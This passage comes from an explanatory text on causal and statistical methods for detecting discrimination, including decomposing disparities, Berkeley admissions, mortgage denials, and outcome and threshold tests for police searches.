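The dispute over subset ignorability began with an early version of the paper by Gaebler and colleagues. In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo call the condition a "knife-edge" case. If officers discriminate in stops, minority stops are a mix of assaults and jaywalking, while white stops are mostly assaults. The condition would then hold only if different biases cancelled out exactly, so that the two groups responded to race perceived after the stop as if they were comparable. Even a perfect experiment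 that randomly assigned civilians to officers would not guarantee this.

The argument is convincing for police use of force, because an officer's suspicion or mood can influence both the stop and the use of force, and it seldom appears in the records. But Knox and colleagues themselves list situations where subset ignorability holds without coincidence. One is that officers don't discriminate in stops. Another is that no unrecorded factor influences both the first decision and the second, which they find implausible when the same officer makes both.

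The assumption that cases with similar records are comparable is much more plausible for prosecutors' decisions than for arrests. An officer's suspicion may explain an arrest, but it normally reaches the prosecutor only through the file. Once the analyst has the same file, that suspicion can't bias the comparison. In the simulated county, likewise, real behaviour influences arrests but reaches the prosecutor only through the report. In practice, the comparison depends on whether the analyst has everything the prosecutor used, including what the officer said about the suspect in any phone call.

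Gaebler and colleagues have since acknowledged that single-decider cases are difficult, specifically police use of force, where it is hard to imagine changing an officer's perception of race after the encounter has begun. They allow for exceptions. For example, an officer might stop a driver after glimpsing their skin tone, then revise their impression of the driver's race on seeing the name on the licence.

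The same distinction applies to lending. If customers apply through a website and officers see only the form, the regulator can measure the officers' treatment of applicants even if earlier discrimination influenced who applied. If the officer who decides also meets customers and talks some of them out of applying, his private impressions influence both who applies and who is approved. A comparison of recorded applications could then miss discrimination or indicate it where there is none. Discrimination is easiest to measure when software scores a standard form and the lender keeps every input.

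### Two unknowns in the New York data

The correction by Knox and colleagues still assumes that race is as good as random across encounters in the same context. This assumption would fail if officers who use force more readily also patrol blocks with more minority residents. Minorities would then experience more force even if each officer treated everyone alike. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) relaxes this assumption together with the one about stops.

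Their method first fills in the missing encounters. Suppose the records for one place and time contain one minority stop and one white stop, both with force, so the gap in the rate of force is zero. If officers would stop a minority civilian but not a white one in half of all encounters that could lead to a stop, two white encounters are missing from the records. Neither involved force, so the white rate falls from 1 to ⅓ and the gap rises from 0 to ⅔.

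The next step allows the odds of meeting a minority civilian to differ between two encounters in the same context. A number Γ (gamma) limits how much they can differ, and with Γ = 1 the odds are equal. For each larger value, the analyst looks for the pattern of encounters that is least favourable to a finding of discrimination and tests whether the finding still holds. The analyst must decide how many encounters are missing before this step, because the possible patterns depend on that number.

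Leavitt and colleagues studied New York stops of males aged 17 to 26 from 2003 to 2013, excluding stops where a dispatcher had sent the officer after a particular suspect. They compared stops that shared the same precinct, season, type of shift and other factors, as well as the same beat where the police had recorded it. The rate of force was 2.3 percentage points higher for minorities. If officers did not discriminate in stops, a Γ of 1.06 would make this gap statistically insignificant. If 34% of stops were discriminatory, in line with the earlier estimates, Γ would have to reach 1.33.

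A Γ of 1.33 still allows only a modest difference. If one encounter has a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian, another in the same context could have a 57% chance. Census figures show that about 77% of the encounters were in areas where the racial mix varied enough between blocks to produce such a difference. But the census counts residents rather than people on the street, and it doesn't record where officers went.

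The estimate that 39% of force against minorities was discriminatory depends heavily on an assumption about patrols that nobody has checked. This doesn't show that officers treat people equally, since even when Γ is large enough for the confidence interval to include zero, most of the interval lies on the side of more force against minorities. Studies of how officers choose their routes would help to settle the question and identify the right remedy. A police force can change its training and its rules on force if officers respond differently to similar people, but it may need to change how it deploys officers if those quickest to use force spend more time in minority areas.

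### Situation testing for one complainant

Benchmark studies estimate averages, but a person who complains of discrimination wants to know about her own case. *Situation testing* originally meant the in-person tests that came before correspondence studies. In 2011, Binh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini adapted the idea to records of past decisions by using nearest neighbours. For each complainant, a program finds the k most similar cases in her own group and the k most similar in the other group. The measure of similarity ignores the protected attribute. The program flags her case if the refusal rate among the cases from her own group exceeds the rate among the others by more than a threshold.

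In the earlier example, the refused minority applicant came from the north and had no steady income. The officers refused 80% of minority applicants like her and 70% of similar majority applicants. With only ten neighbours in each group, the standard error of this ten-point difference would be about 19 points, so the program could easily miss the difference or flag one that arose by chance. A larger k reduces this noise but brings in less similar people. The analyst also has to decide what counts as similar, for instance how many dollars of income equal a year of employment. The method still needs subset ignorability, because a neighbour who matches on the recorded fields may differ on something the officers saw.

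Jose Alvarez and Ruggieri proposed *counterfactual situation testing* in 2023. They argue that a majority applicant with the same file as the complainant may be the wrong person to compare her with, because belonging to the minority may have influenced what is in her file. Their method uses a causal model to estimate what her file would have contained had she belonged to the majority. It then compares the decisions for minority applicants whose files resemble her actual file with those for majority applicants whose files resemble the altered one.

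The lender's model gives a 40% chance that this applicant would have had a steady income if she had belonged to the majority. In that case, she is compared with majority applicants from the north who have steady incomes, only 30% of whom the officers refused. The difference in refusal rates then grows from 10 percentage points to 50.

The larger figure depends on the accuracy of the model's equation for income. It is also broader, because 40 of the 50 points come from the weight that officers give to income and from local employers' preference for the majority. Like a within-group effect, it suits a complaint about the income criterion better than one about how the officers treated her religion, for which the figure is still ten points.

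## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

By comparing similar applicants, the regulator can attribute ten of the lender's 24 points to how the officers treat religion. An impact claim may depend on the other 14, so she also needs to know how many of them come from income and how many from region. We could calculate from the lender's equations that eight come from income and six from region, but no regulator has those equations. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, defined the direct, indirect and spurious parts for any causal model and worked out when records of past decisions are enough to calculate them. They call the result the *causal explanation formula*.

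### From one group's approval rate to the other's

The formula starts with the minority applicants and changes one thing at a time until nothing separates them from the majority.

| Applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Minority applicants as they were | 42% |
| The same people, if the officers had treated them as members of the majority | 52% |
| The same people, if they had also had the incomes they would have had as members of the majority | 60% |
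| Majority applicants as they were | 66% |

The step from 42% to 52% changes only how the officers respond to religion, and the step from 52% to 60% changes only income. The last six points come from region, because 80% of the minority applicants grew up in the north, compared with 20% of the others. The steps of 10, 8 and 6 points must add up to 24 because each starts where the previous one ended.

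The rates of 52% and 60% are counterfactual. Let D(a) be the decision an applicant would have received had her religion been a. Let D(a, W(a′)) be the decision if the officers had responded to religion a while her income was what it would have been under religion a′. The 52% is P[D(a0, W(a1)) = 1 | a1], and the 60% is P[D(a0) = 1 | a1]. Region keeps its actual value throughout, since religion doesn't influence it.

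Zhang and Bareinboim define three effects of a change from a0 to a1:

- *Counterfactual direct effect*: DE(a0→a1 | a) = P[D(a1, W(a0)) = 1 | a] − P[D(a0) = 1 | a]
- *Counterfactual indirect effect*: IE(a0→a1 | a) = P[D(a0, W(a1)) = 1 | a] − P[D(a0) = 1 | a]
- *Counterfactual spurious effect*: SE(a0→a1) = P[D(a0) = 1 | a1] − P(D = 1 | a0)

The direct effect changes the religion that the officers respond to and holds income fixed, while the indirect effect does the opposite. The letter after the bar is the group the analyst averages over. The spurious effect compares two groups with religion set to a0 for both, so the effects of religion cannot explain any difference between them.

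The formula takes three steps to derive:

1. Start with the total disparity, P(D=1 | a1) − P(D=1 | a0), and both subtract and add P[D(a0) = 1 | a1]. This splits the total into P(D=1 | a1) − P[D(a0) = 1 | a1], which is 42 − 60 = −18 points for the lender, and SE(a0→a1), which is 60 − 66 = −6.
2. Split the −18 in the same way, using P[D(a0, W(a1)) = 1 | a1]. One half is 52 − 60 = −8, which is IE(a0→a1 | a1).
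3. The other half is 42 − 52 = −10. It concerns the officers' response to religion, but it runs in the opposite direction from the definition. The direct effect of changing minority applicants to the majority religion, DE(a1→a0 | a1), is 52 − 42 = +10. It therefore enters the sum with a minus sign.

The result is

total disparity = SE(a0→a1) + IE(a0→a1 | a1) − DE(a1→a0 | a1)

or −6 − 8 − 10 = −24. The minus sign doesn't mean that direct discrimination reduces the disparity. The +10 is what minority applicants would gain if the officers ignored their religion, and subtracting this gain gives what they lose now.

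The derivation only adds and subtracts the same quantities, so the formula holds whatever the equations look like. The formula doesn't provide a way to find the counterfactual rates.

### An invented admissions office

A university has an easy department, which admits 60% of men and 62% of women, and a hard one, which admits 30% of men and 32% of women. Among applicants, 30% of men and 70% of women apply to the hard department. Women are a1 and men are a0, department is the intermediate variable W, and there are no common causes.

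The university admits 0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 32 = 41% of women and 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51% of men, a disparity of −10 points. If the departments had admitted women at the men's rates, they would have admitted 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39% of them. The direct part is therefore 41 − 39 = +2 points, because each department admits women at a slightly higher rate than men. The indirect part, which comes from department choice, is 39 − 51 = −12 points.

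In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the disparity even if both are measured from men to women, but they don't when the size of the direct effect depends on the department. Suppose the hard department admits 42% of women instead of 32%. The university then admits 48% of women and 51% of men, a disparity of −3 points. Giving men the women's admission rate in each department would raise their overall rate to 56%, a direct effect of +5. Giving them the women's choice of departments instead would lower it to 39%, an indirect effect of −12. The two effects add up to −7, not −3. The four-point difference arises because women's advantage is 10 points larger in the hard department, and the share of women who choose that department is 40 points higher than the share of men (0.4 × 10 = 4).

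Zhang and Bareinboim's formula takes the direct effect for the reverse change and so includes those four points in it, which gives 48 − 39 = +9 direct and −12 indirect. They also give a version that starts from the other group:

total disparity = DE(a0→a1 | a0) − SE(a1→a0) − IE(a1→a0 | a0)

In this version the direct part is +5 and the indirect part is −8. Both versions are correct but describe different people. The 9 points are the average advantage the women who applied received, while the 5 points are the advantage men would have received if the departments had treated them as women. An investigator with a complaint from group a1 will usually want the version averaged over a1, because it describes what happened to the people who complained.

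### Calculating the parts from records

In a longer technical report with the same title, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) prove that each part can be calculated from ordinary records if the causal diagram is right. Written as they enter the formula, the parts are:

- Direct: Σ [P(D=1 | a1, w, z) − P(D=1 | a0, w, z)] P(w | a1, z) P(z | a1)
- Indirect: Σ P(D=1 | a0, w, z) [P(w | a1, z) − P(w | a0, z)] P(z | a1)
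- Spurious: Σ P(D=1 | a0, w, z) P(w | a0, z) [P(z | a1) − P(z | a0)]

Each sum runs over all values of w and z. For the lender, the analyst needs the approval rate for each combination of religion, income and region, the share of each religion with a steady income in each region, and the share of each religion from each region. To compute each part, the analyst replaces one of these quantities with the other group's and holds the rest fixed. For example, the spurious part uses the majority's approval rate in each region (68% in the south and 58% in the north) and equals 68 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 58 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −6 points.

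The direct part is the same comparison of similar cases that benchmark analysis makes, weighted by the files of the disadvantaged group. The indirect part needs more, because the analyst must also know what the minority's incomes would have been. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The protected attribute does not influence Z.
- No unrecorded factor influences the decision together with A, W or Z.
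- No unrecorded factor influences W together with A or Z.
- The records contain cases from both groups wherever the equations compare them.

An unrecorded link between A and Z does not bias the estimates, but an unrecorded common cause of income and approval does, and it can distort even the direct part. Suppose family wealth helps people find steady work and also impresses loan officers, but the records omit it. Suppose also that local employers prefer the majority, so minority members who found steady work are likely to have had more help from their families. Among applicants with the same income, those from the minority will then tend to be wealthier, and their wealth will hide some of the penalty for their religion. Zhang and Bareinboim show that certain experiments can recover the three parts in such a case, but the experiments would have to assign the attribute itself.

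If every equation is a simple sum, the analyst can find each part by multiplying regression coefficients along its path, as with the lender's eight points through income. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed this method in the 1920s, and social scientists have used it widely since the 1960s. In 2001 Judea Pearl extended it to equations of any form, but only for direct and indirect effects. Zhang and Bareinboim added the spurious part, which an analyst needs to explain a gap in actual records.

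If a path is absent from the diagram, the corresponding effect is zero. An effect can also be zero when its path is present, as the direct effect is for the coin-tossing lender.

### Berkeley in 1973

In 1973, Berkeley accepted 44.3% of applications from men and 34.6% of those from women, a gap of 9.7 percentage points. These figures cover 12,763 applications (8,442 from men and 4,321 from women) to about 101 departments and programmes, according to R Documentation's *University California Berkeley Graduate Admissions*, a guide to a dataset for the statistical language R.

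Plečko and Bareinboim give the gap as 14%, which matches the data for the six largest departments alone, a subset many textbooks use. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* reports that those departments admitted 44.5% of 2,691 men and 30.4% of 1,835 women, a gap of 14.1 percentage points.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
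| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Only 7% of the women did.

With women as a1, the formula splits the −14.1 points into a direct part of +0.1 and an indirect part of −14.3, which sum to −14.1 before rounding. The departments treated the women who applied almost exactly as they would have treated men, and the whole gap comes from the choice of department. The version that starts from the men gives +7.1 direct and −21.3 indirect. The two versions disagree because women's largest advantage was in department A, where few women and many men applied. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weight each department by its total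 number of applicants and find average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, an advantage of about four points. These three estimates of the direct effect come from the same table, so any report of the direct effect at Berkeley has to state whose choice of departments it assumes.

None of the three suggests that these departments, taken together, discriminated directly against women. Peter Bickel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the whole university. They found significantly low admission rates for women in four departments and for men in six, and a small overall bias in favour of women after allowing for which departments people applied to.

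The conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of department and admission, but academic record could easily have influenced both. If the women who applied to department A were unusually strong candidates, their 82% admission rate might reflect their strength and could even conceal some discrimination. The table also can't show whether the university should be held responsible for the indirect part.

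Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce the 14 points in a model with two types of department, arts and sciences. Men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to choose a science department, science departments have an admission rate 70 points higher, and sex has no direct effect on admission, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A university that gave men a 14-point advantage in every department would have the same gap if men and women applied to departments in the same proportions, so the total gap is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

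### When the total misleads

In one simulation that Zhang and Bareinboim used to test their measures, a company hires on education alone, and education makes people less religious. The company hires every non-believer and no believers, so the total disparity is −1 (−100 percentage points). The formula attributes the entire disparity to the path religion ← education → hiring, with direct and indirect effects of zero. Older measures that follow only the effects of religion are also near zero, so when a rejected applicant sues, an expert witness who relied on them could not explain the gap.

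The formula gives the right answer for this company's equations, but we couldn't have derived that answer from the records alone. In the simulation, every believer has little education and every non-believer has a lot. A company that ignored education and refused all believers would have produced identical records. The equation for the spurious part requires the hiring rate of non-believers with little education, and the simulation has no such people. A real court could test the company's explanation only if religion and education didn't coincide perfectly, for example by checking whether the company hired the few highly educated believers.

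Another simulation shows that a total near zero can hide large effects. The measured disparity is 0.009, yet the direct effect is −0.81 and the indirect effect is −0.80. Members of group a0 receive a favourable decision 90% of the time. Changing either the attribute that the decision-maker sees or the intermediate variable alone would reduce this to 10%. Changing both would bring it back to 90%, because the second change undoes the first. Adding the two effects would give −1.61, far from the true total. The minus signs in the formula prevent this error, which is extreme here. An unrecorded factor influences all the variables in this simulation, and Zhang and Bareinboim had to estimate the effects from simulated experiments instead of records.

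Few real decision-makers behave like that, but offsetting effects can also occur in more ordinary cases. If the invented university admitted 72% of women in the easy department and 42% in the hard one, it would admit 51% of women and 51% of men overall. The total disparity would be zero because the direct effect of +12 points would cancel the effect of −12 points through the choice of department. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss that both departments favoured women by 12 points.

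Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to compare policies. In their example, group a1 receives the decision 35.2 points more often than group a0, of which 23.1 points are spurious, 4.6 indirect and 7.5 direct. (The printed sum swaps the first two figures, but the policy results show the correct order.) They predict the effect of removing a path by deleting its term. The remaining disparity would be 12.1 points without the spurious path, 27.7 without the direct path and 30.6 without the indirect path, so they conclude that removing the spurious path would reduce the disparity most.

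That ranking is sound, but the figure of 12.1 is less reliable as a forecast. The example uses a logistic curve, on which the effect of one variable depends on the level of the others. Under the same equations, the disparity would fall to 12.1 points if everyone had the level of Z typical of group a1, but to 17.9 points if the decision-maker stopped using Z. The parts of a disparity describe how the present process produces it. Predicting the effect of a reform requires a separate calculation unless the variables' effects simply add up.

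They apply the same reasoning to affirmative action, which in US law must be "narrowly tailored". Their definition allows a direct preference for the disadvantaged group if it is no larger than the disparity that the other paths produce. The invented university could favour women by up to 12 points under this definition, and any more would leave men with the lower admission rate. The definition limits the size of a preference but doesn't settle whether the law permits one.

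### The standard fairness model and business necessity

Real records contain far more than four variables, and few analysts could draw every arrow between them. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend a template, the *standard fairness model*, that sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute A, the common causes Z, the intermediate variables W and the decision D. A and Z may be correlated for any reason. Arrows run from A and Z to W, and from A, Z and W to D. The analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within Z or within W influence one another.

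They illustrate the template with COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. Non-white people were nine percentage points more likely than white people to be classified as high-risk. Age and sex go into Z, because race doesn't cause them but the groups may differ in both. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge go into W. An analyst can then ask how much of the nine points comes from differences in age and sex, how much from criminal records and current charges, and how much from race itself.

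Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a practical procedure, which they call the Fairness Cookbook, with a software package named *faircause*. In outline, an analyst takes the following steps:

1. Choose the attribute and the decision, and sort the remaining variables into Z and W.
2. Consider whether unrecorded factors connect these groups, since the ordinary estimating equations assume they don't.
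3. Estimate the direct, indirect and spurious parts. A direct part that differs from zero is evidence of disparate treatment.
4. Decide which variables business necessity covers, and add up the parts of the disparity that remain. These are evidence of disparate impact.

Business necessity thus becomes a list of allowed paths. If a court accepts that the lender needs to consider steady income, the eight indirect points are excused and the lender is still liable for the other 16. If the court also accepts the northern branch's smaller budget as a justification, only the ten direct points remain. The data can establish the size of each part, but the list has to come from the law and from evidence about the business.

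The three-way split can be too coarse for such a list. W may include both steady income and the applicant's postcode, and a court might allow the use of income but not postcode. The analyst then has to divide the indirect part further, which requires knowing how postcode and income influence each other. Similarly, in the COMPAS example, a court might allow prior convictions as a predictor but object to prior arrests if the police arrest black people more readily.

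Allowed variables can also carry part of the spurious effect. Suppose growing up in the north lowers an applicant's chance of a steady income by ten points. Because region influences both religion and income, this would add 0.1 × 40 × 0.6 = 2.4 points to the spurious part. Those 2.4 points would come only from the officers' response to income. A lender that has justified its income criterion will argue that the justification also covers these points, so an analyst who excuses only the indirect part would overstate how much of the disparity the lender still has to justify.

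### Mortgage denials in New York

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, applied a similar method to 89,465 real applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. The data came from reports that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders denied 17.0% of the 6,744 black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Because the outcome measured is denial, a positive number means black applicants did worse.

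An applicant's finances here are their income, credit score, ratio of debt to income, and ratio of loan to property value. The direct effect is the difference between the rates at which lenders would deny black and white applicants if both groups' finances were drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. The indirect effect is the change in denials when black applicants instead have finances typical of black applicants.

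Rajamanickam estimated a total effect of 7.9 points from a sample of 30,000 applications. This estimate differs from the raw gap because it adjusts for neighbourhood.

| Part of the gap | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

The indirect part is about 77% of the total. Debt relative to income accounts for 2.4 points of it, credit score for 1.6, income for 1.4 and loan size relative to property value for 0.7. Rajamanickam concludes that ending direct discrimination would leave about three-quarters of the gap, and calls the direct part, 1.9 points, a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

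The credit scores undermine both conclusions. The public data don't include actual scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for denied applications. Those rates and reasons result from the lender's decision, but the method requires information that existed before the decision.

Inferring missing credit scores from lenders' decisions can hide direct discrimination. Suppose black and white applicants have identical credit scores, but lenders deny 20% of black applicants and 10% of white ones, with the difference due entirely to race. An analyst without the scores assigns a low score to everyone who was denied and a high score to everyone else. Applicants with the same inferred score then have the same denial rate regardless of race, so the direct effect appears to be zero and the whole ten-point gap seems to run through credit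 scores. Inferring scores from interest rates can mislead in the same way. If lenders charge black borrowers more than equally creditworthy white borrowers, the inferred scores of the black borrowers will be too low.

The errors in the inferred scores depend on the decision, so they may make the indirect part too large. Rajamanickam treats them as random measurement error, which would probably make the indirect part too small, but they aren't random in the sense this requires. The indirect part could still be too small if black applicants had lower actual scores and the inferred scores captured only some of the difference. The analysis would then mistake part of the effect of credit history for direct discrimination. Without the actual scores, nobody can tell which error is larger.

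The study's proof does not support its further claim to allow for unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, that influence both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. One step treats the denial rate that applicants would have if they all had certain finances as equal to the rate among applicants who actually have them. This holds only if applicants of the same race and neighbourhood who differ in their recorded finances are otherwise comparable. Inherited wealth would violate that condition if lenders took it into account.

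The study establishes that black applicants in New York had lower incomes and higher debts relative to income, and borrowed more relative to the value of the property. These differences very probably explain part of the gap, but the 77% is not a reliable estimate of how much. Even under the study's assumptions, the interval for the direct effect nearly reaches zero. A regulator could obtain the actual credit scores from the lenders and repeat the analysis, which would remove the most serious of these problems.

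### The dispute over spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim would count the lender's six points through region as a form of discrimination, while Loftus and colleagues would not. Zhang and Bareinboim want a measure that detects redlining, the practice of denying loans or insurance to whole areas. A bank that does this can exclude most of a racial group without considering an applicant's race. But in Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example, they treat education as a legitimate criterion, even though the entire disparity there is spurious. They therefore use "spurious discrimination" to mean a gap that someone has to justify, and a good justification may exist.

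If region is treated as a protected attribute, as Loftus and colleagues suggest, everyone from the north has a complaint, including the fifth of majority applicants who grew up there, because the lender takes ten points off every northerner's chance of approval. The spurious effect measures only the difference between the two religions' average losses, 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points. If both religions were spread equally across the regions, the spurious effect would be zero, but northerners would still lose ten points each.

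Zhang and Bareinboim's accounting is more useful for investigating disparate impact. The legal question is whether a policy caused a gap between religions, and the northern branch's smaller budget caused six points of that gap. Whether religion caused anybody to grow up in the north is irrelevant. US law also doesn't generally protect people based on the region where they grew up. In a disparate-treatment case, Loftus and colleagues are right to leave out the six points, because officers who never considered religion would produce them too.

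Part of the disagreement disappears once the analyst decides which variable came first. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a common cause, but race has long influenced where Americans can live. If race influences postcode, postcode belongs in W, and the effect of redlining is an indirect effect of race. Rajamanickam acknowledges the same difficulty with neighbourhood data and notes that moving these data from Z to W would increase the indirect share.

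In Zhang and Bareinboim's formula, moving a variable between Z and W doesn't change the direct part, which compares people who match on both and weights each comparison by how common those values are in the disadvantaged group's files. The move only changes how the rest of the disparity is divided between the indirect and spurious parts. A regulator who can't determine whether region influenced religion or the reverse can therefore still report ten direct points and 14 points from income and region together.

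## Judging decisions by what happened afterwards

The lender's officers gave more weight to steady income than to anything else, and it accounts for eight of the 24 points. Whether that weight was reasonable depends on how often people with and without a steady income repay, and none of the methods described so far uses repayment. Other methods compare past decisions with Y, the outcome the decision-maker was meant to foresee. An investigator can use them to test whether the officers treated equally qualified people alike.

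Suppose 90% of the lender's applicants with a steady income would repay a loan, as would 70% of those without a steady income, whatever their religion or region.

### Becker's outcome test

The *outcome test*, based on an idea the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957, checks for discrimination by comparing the success rates of decisions across groups. If a lender holds minority applicants to a higher standard, those it approves should repay more often than other borrowers. If police officers search minority drivers on weaker evidence, they should find contraband less often than when they search other drivers. Researchers on policing call these success rates *hit rates*.

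The analyst doesn't need to know what the decision-maker saw. An officer may have searched a driver for looking nervous without recording that reason. If nervousness is a good sign of guilt, the hit rate will still reflect it. The test therefore avoids much of the omitted-variable bias that affects comparisons of similar cases.

The outcome test can mislead because a success rate averages over strong and weak cases, while a double standard concerns the weakest case on which the decision-maker will still act. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell the high-risk drivers from the low-risk ones. They search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. The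 hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that officers require less evidence to search black drivers, even though they apply the same threshold to everyone.

The test can also miss a double standard. Suppose half of the drivers in group A have a 20% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 60% chance, while every driver in group B has a 40% chance. Officers search drivers in group A if their chance is at least 10%, but drivers in group B only if it is at least 30%. They therefore search everyone, and the hit rate is 40% in both groups. If the officers had applied group B's threshold to group A, they would not have searched the half of group A with a 20% chance.

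Becker's test would mislead the lender's regulator too. Among approved applicants, 74% of the minority and 83% of the others had a steady income, so 84.8% of minority borrowers and 86.5% of the others repaid. By Becker's reasoning, the minority's lower repayment rate suggests the officers were slightly too generous to them, although the officers had lowered every minority applicant's chance of approval by ten points.

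In 2001 John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued that averages can be good enough in policing because drivers respond to the police. If officers search one kind of driver more, those drivers become less willing to carry contraband, until the average driver is as likely to have it as the marginal one. Simoiu and colleagues note that critics replied that this requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

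### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues estimate the thresholds themselves. Their *threshold test* uses a simple model of a traffic stop:

1. The officer estimates the chance, p, that the driver is carrying contraband. Among drivers of one race whom one department stops, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with a mean and a spread.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, a threshold that can differ by race and department.
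3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

For each race in each department, the search rate is then P(p ≥ t) and the hit rate is E[p | p ≥ t]. The probability p reflects everything the officer noticed, whether or not it was recorded.

The search rate and the hit rate alone cannot determine three unknowns: the mean of risk, its spread and the threshold for searching. In one illustration, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be a double standard against red drivers. If risk varies more among blue drivers, the figures fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well, which would be a double standard against blue drivers.

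To choose between such explanations, Simoiu and colleagues assume that the mean and the spread each combine a race component with a department component, and that each race's component is the same in every department. With 100 departments and four racial groups, the model has 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014.

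| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14% to 16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3% to 10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5% to 8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11% to 16% |

The hit rates of black and white drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice the threshold for black drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests give opposite results. Police there found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers by Becker's reasoning. The estimated thresholds are 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers.

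The model closely reproduces the observed rates, but different thresholds can produce the same rates, so the fit doesn't prove that the thresholds are right. The Raleigh result depends on the model's estimate that black drivers include more people whose guilt is easy to see. Simoiu and colleagues have some independent support for this estimate. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of black drivers, and 52% of such searches succeed. The thresholds could also differ for a reason other than discrimination. If officers search more readily at night and stop more black drivers at night, black drivers will face a lower threshold on average even if officers ignore race.

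The threshold test was slow to run until Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced its beta distributions with curves that are easier to compute, in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017). They ran it nearly 100 times, mainly on 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York, in less than a day. The earlier version would have taken about two months. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applies the test to traffic stops across the United States and describes it as a hybrid of outcome and benchmark analysis.

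A simpler way to combine the benchmark and outcome tests is to run both and see whether they agree. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test*, Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two must be right under a common statistical assumption, so an analyst can rely on them when they agree. The assumption fails for the red and blue drivers when the thresholds are 30% and 25%, since both tests then point to the wrong group. Gaebler and Goel report that the assumption holds approximately in real data on lending, education and criminal justice. They found evidence of widespread racial discrimination when they analyzed 2.8 million police stops across California.

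All these tests are designed to detect a double standard, so they miss officers who use race itself as evidence. An officer passes the threshold test if she applies the same threshold to everyone, even if she searches more black drivers because she correctly believes that race helps to predict guilt. Economists call this use of race *statistical discrimination*. US law generally forbids it in searches, and an experiment that changed only the driver's race would reveal it.

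### What marginal cases can show

Economists have tried to find the marginal cases directly, for example by comparing strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023) argue in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that even an analyst who knew the outcomes of marginal cases perfectly could conclude very little about bias without a strong assumption about how judges decide.

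A hypothetical judge decides which defendants to release before trial. She worries about misconduct, which here means missing a court date or committing a crime, but she also doesn't want people to lose their jobs. She therefore releases employed defendants whose risk of misconduct is at most 40% and unemployed defendants whose risk is at most 20%, whatever their race.

| Defendant | Risk of misconduct | Highest risk she accepts | Decision |
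|---|---|---|---|
| Black, employed | 10% | 40% | Release |
| Black, unemployed | 20% | 20% | Release, just |
| White, employed | 40% | 40% | Release, just |
| White, unemployed | 50% | 20% | Detain |

Her marginal black defendants have a 20% risk and her marginal white defendants a 40% risk. An analyst who can't see employment would conclude that the judge holds black defendants to a stricter standard, but she applies the same rule to both races. This error can occur even if both groups have the same employment rate, such as 50%. Canay and colleagues prove that such errors can go in any direction, including a finding of bias against the group that the judge favours.

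The test is valid if each judge has a single limit for each race and that limit doesn't vary with anything hidden from the analyst. The difference between the marginal risks then equals the difference between the limits. The threshold test makes a similar assumption for each police department. Analysts can partly check the assumption about judges, because it implies that more lenient judges release riskier people at the margin. Canay and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for loan officers, whose aim is well measured and who have detailed data on past borrowers. Even if the assumption holds, a stricter limit could come from dislike of a group, mistaken predictions about it, or other consequences that the judge considers.

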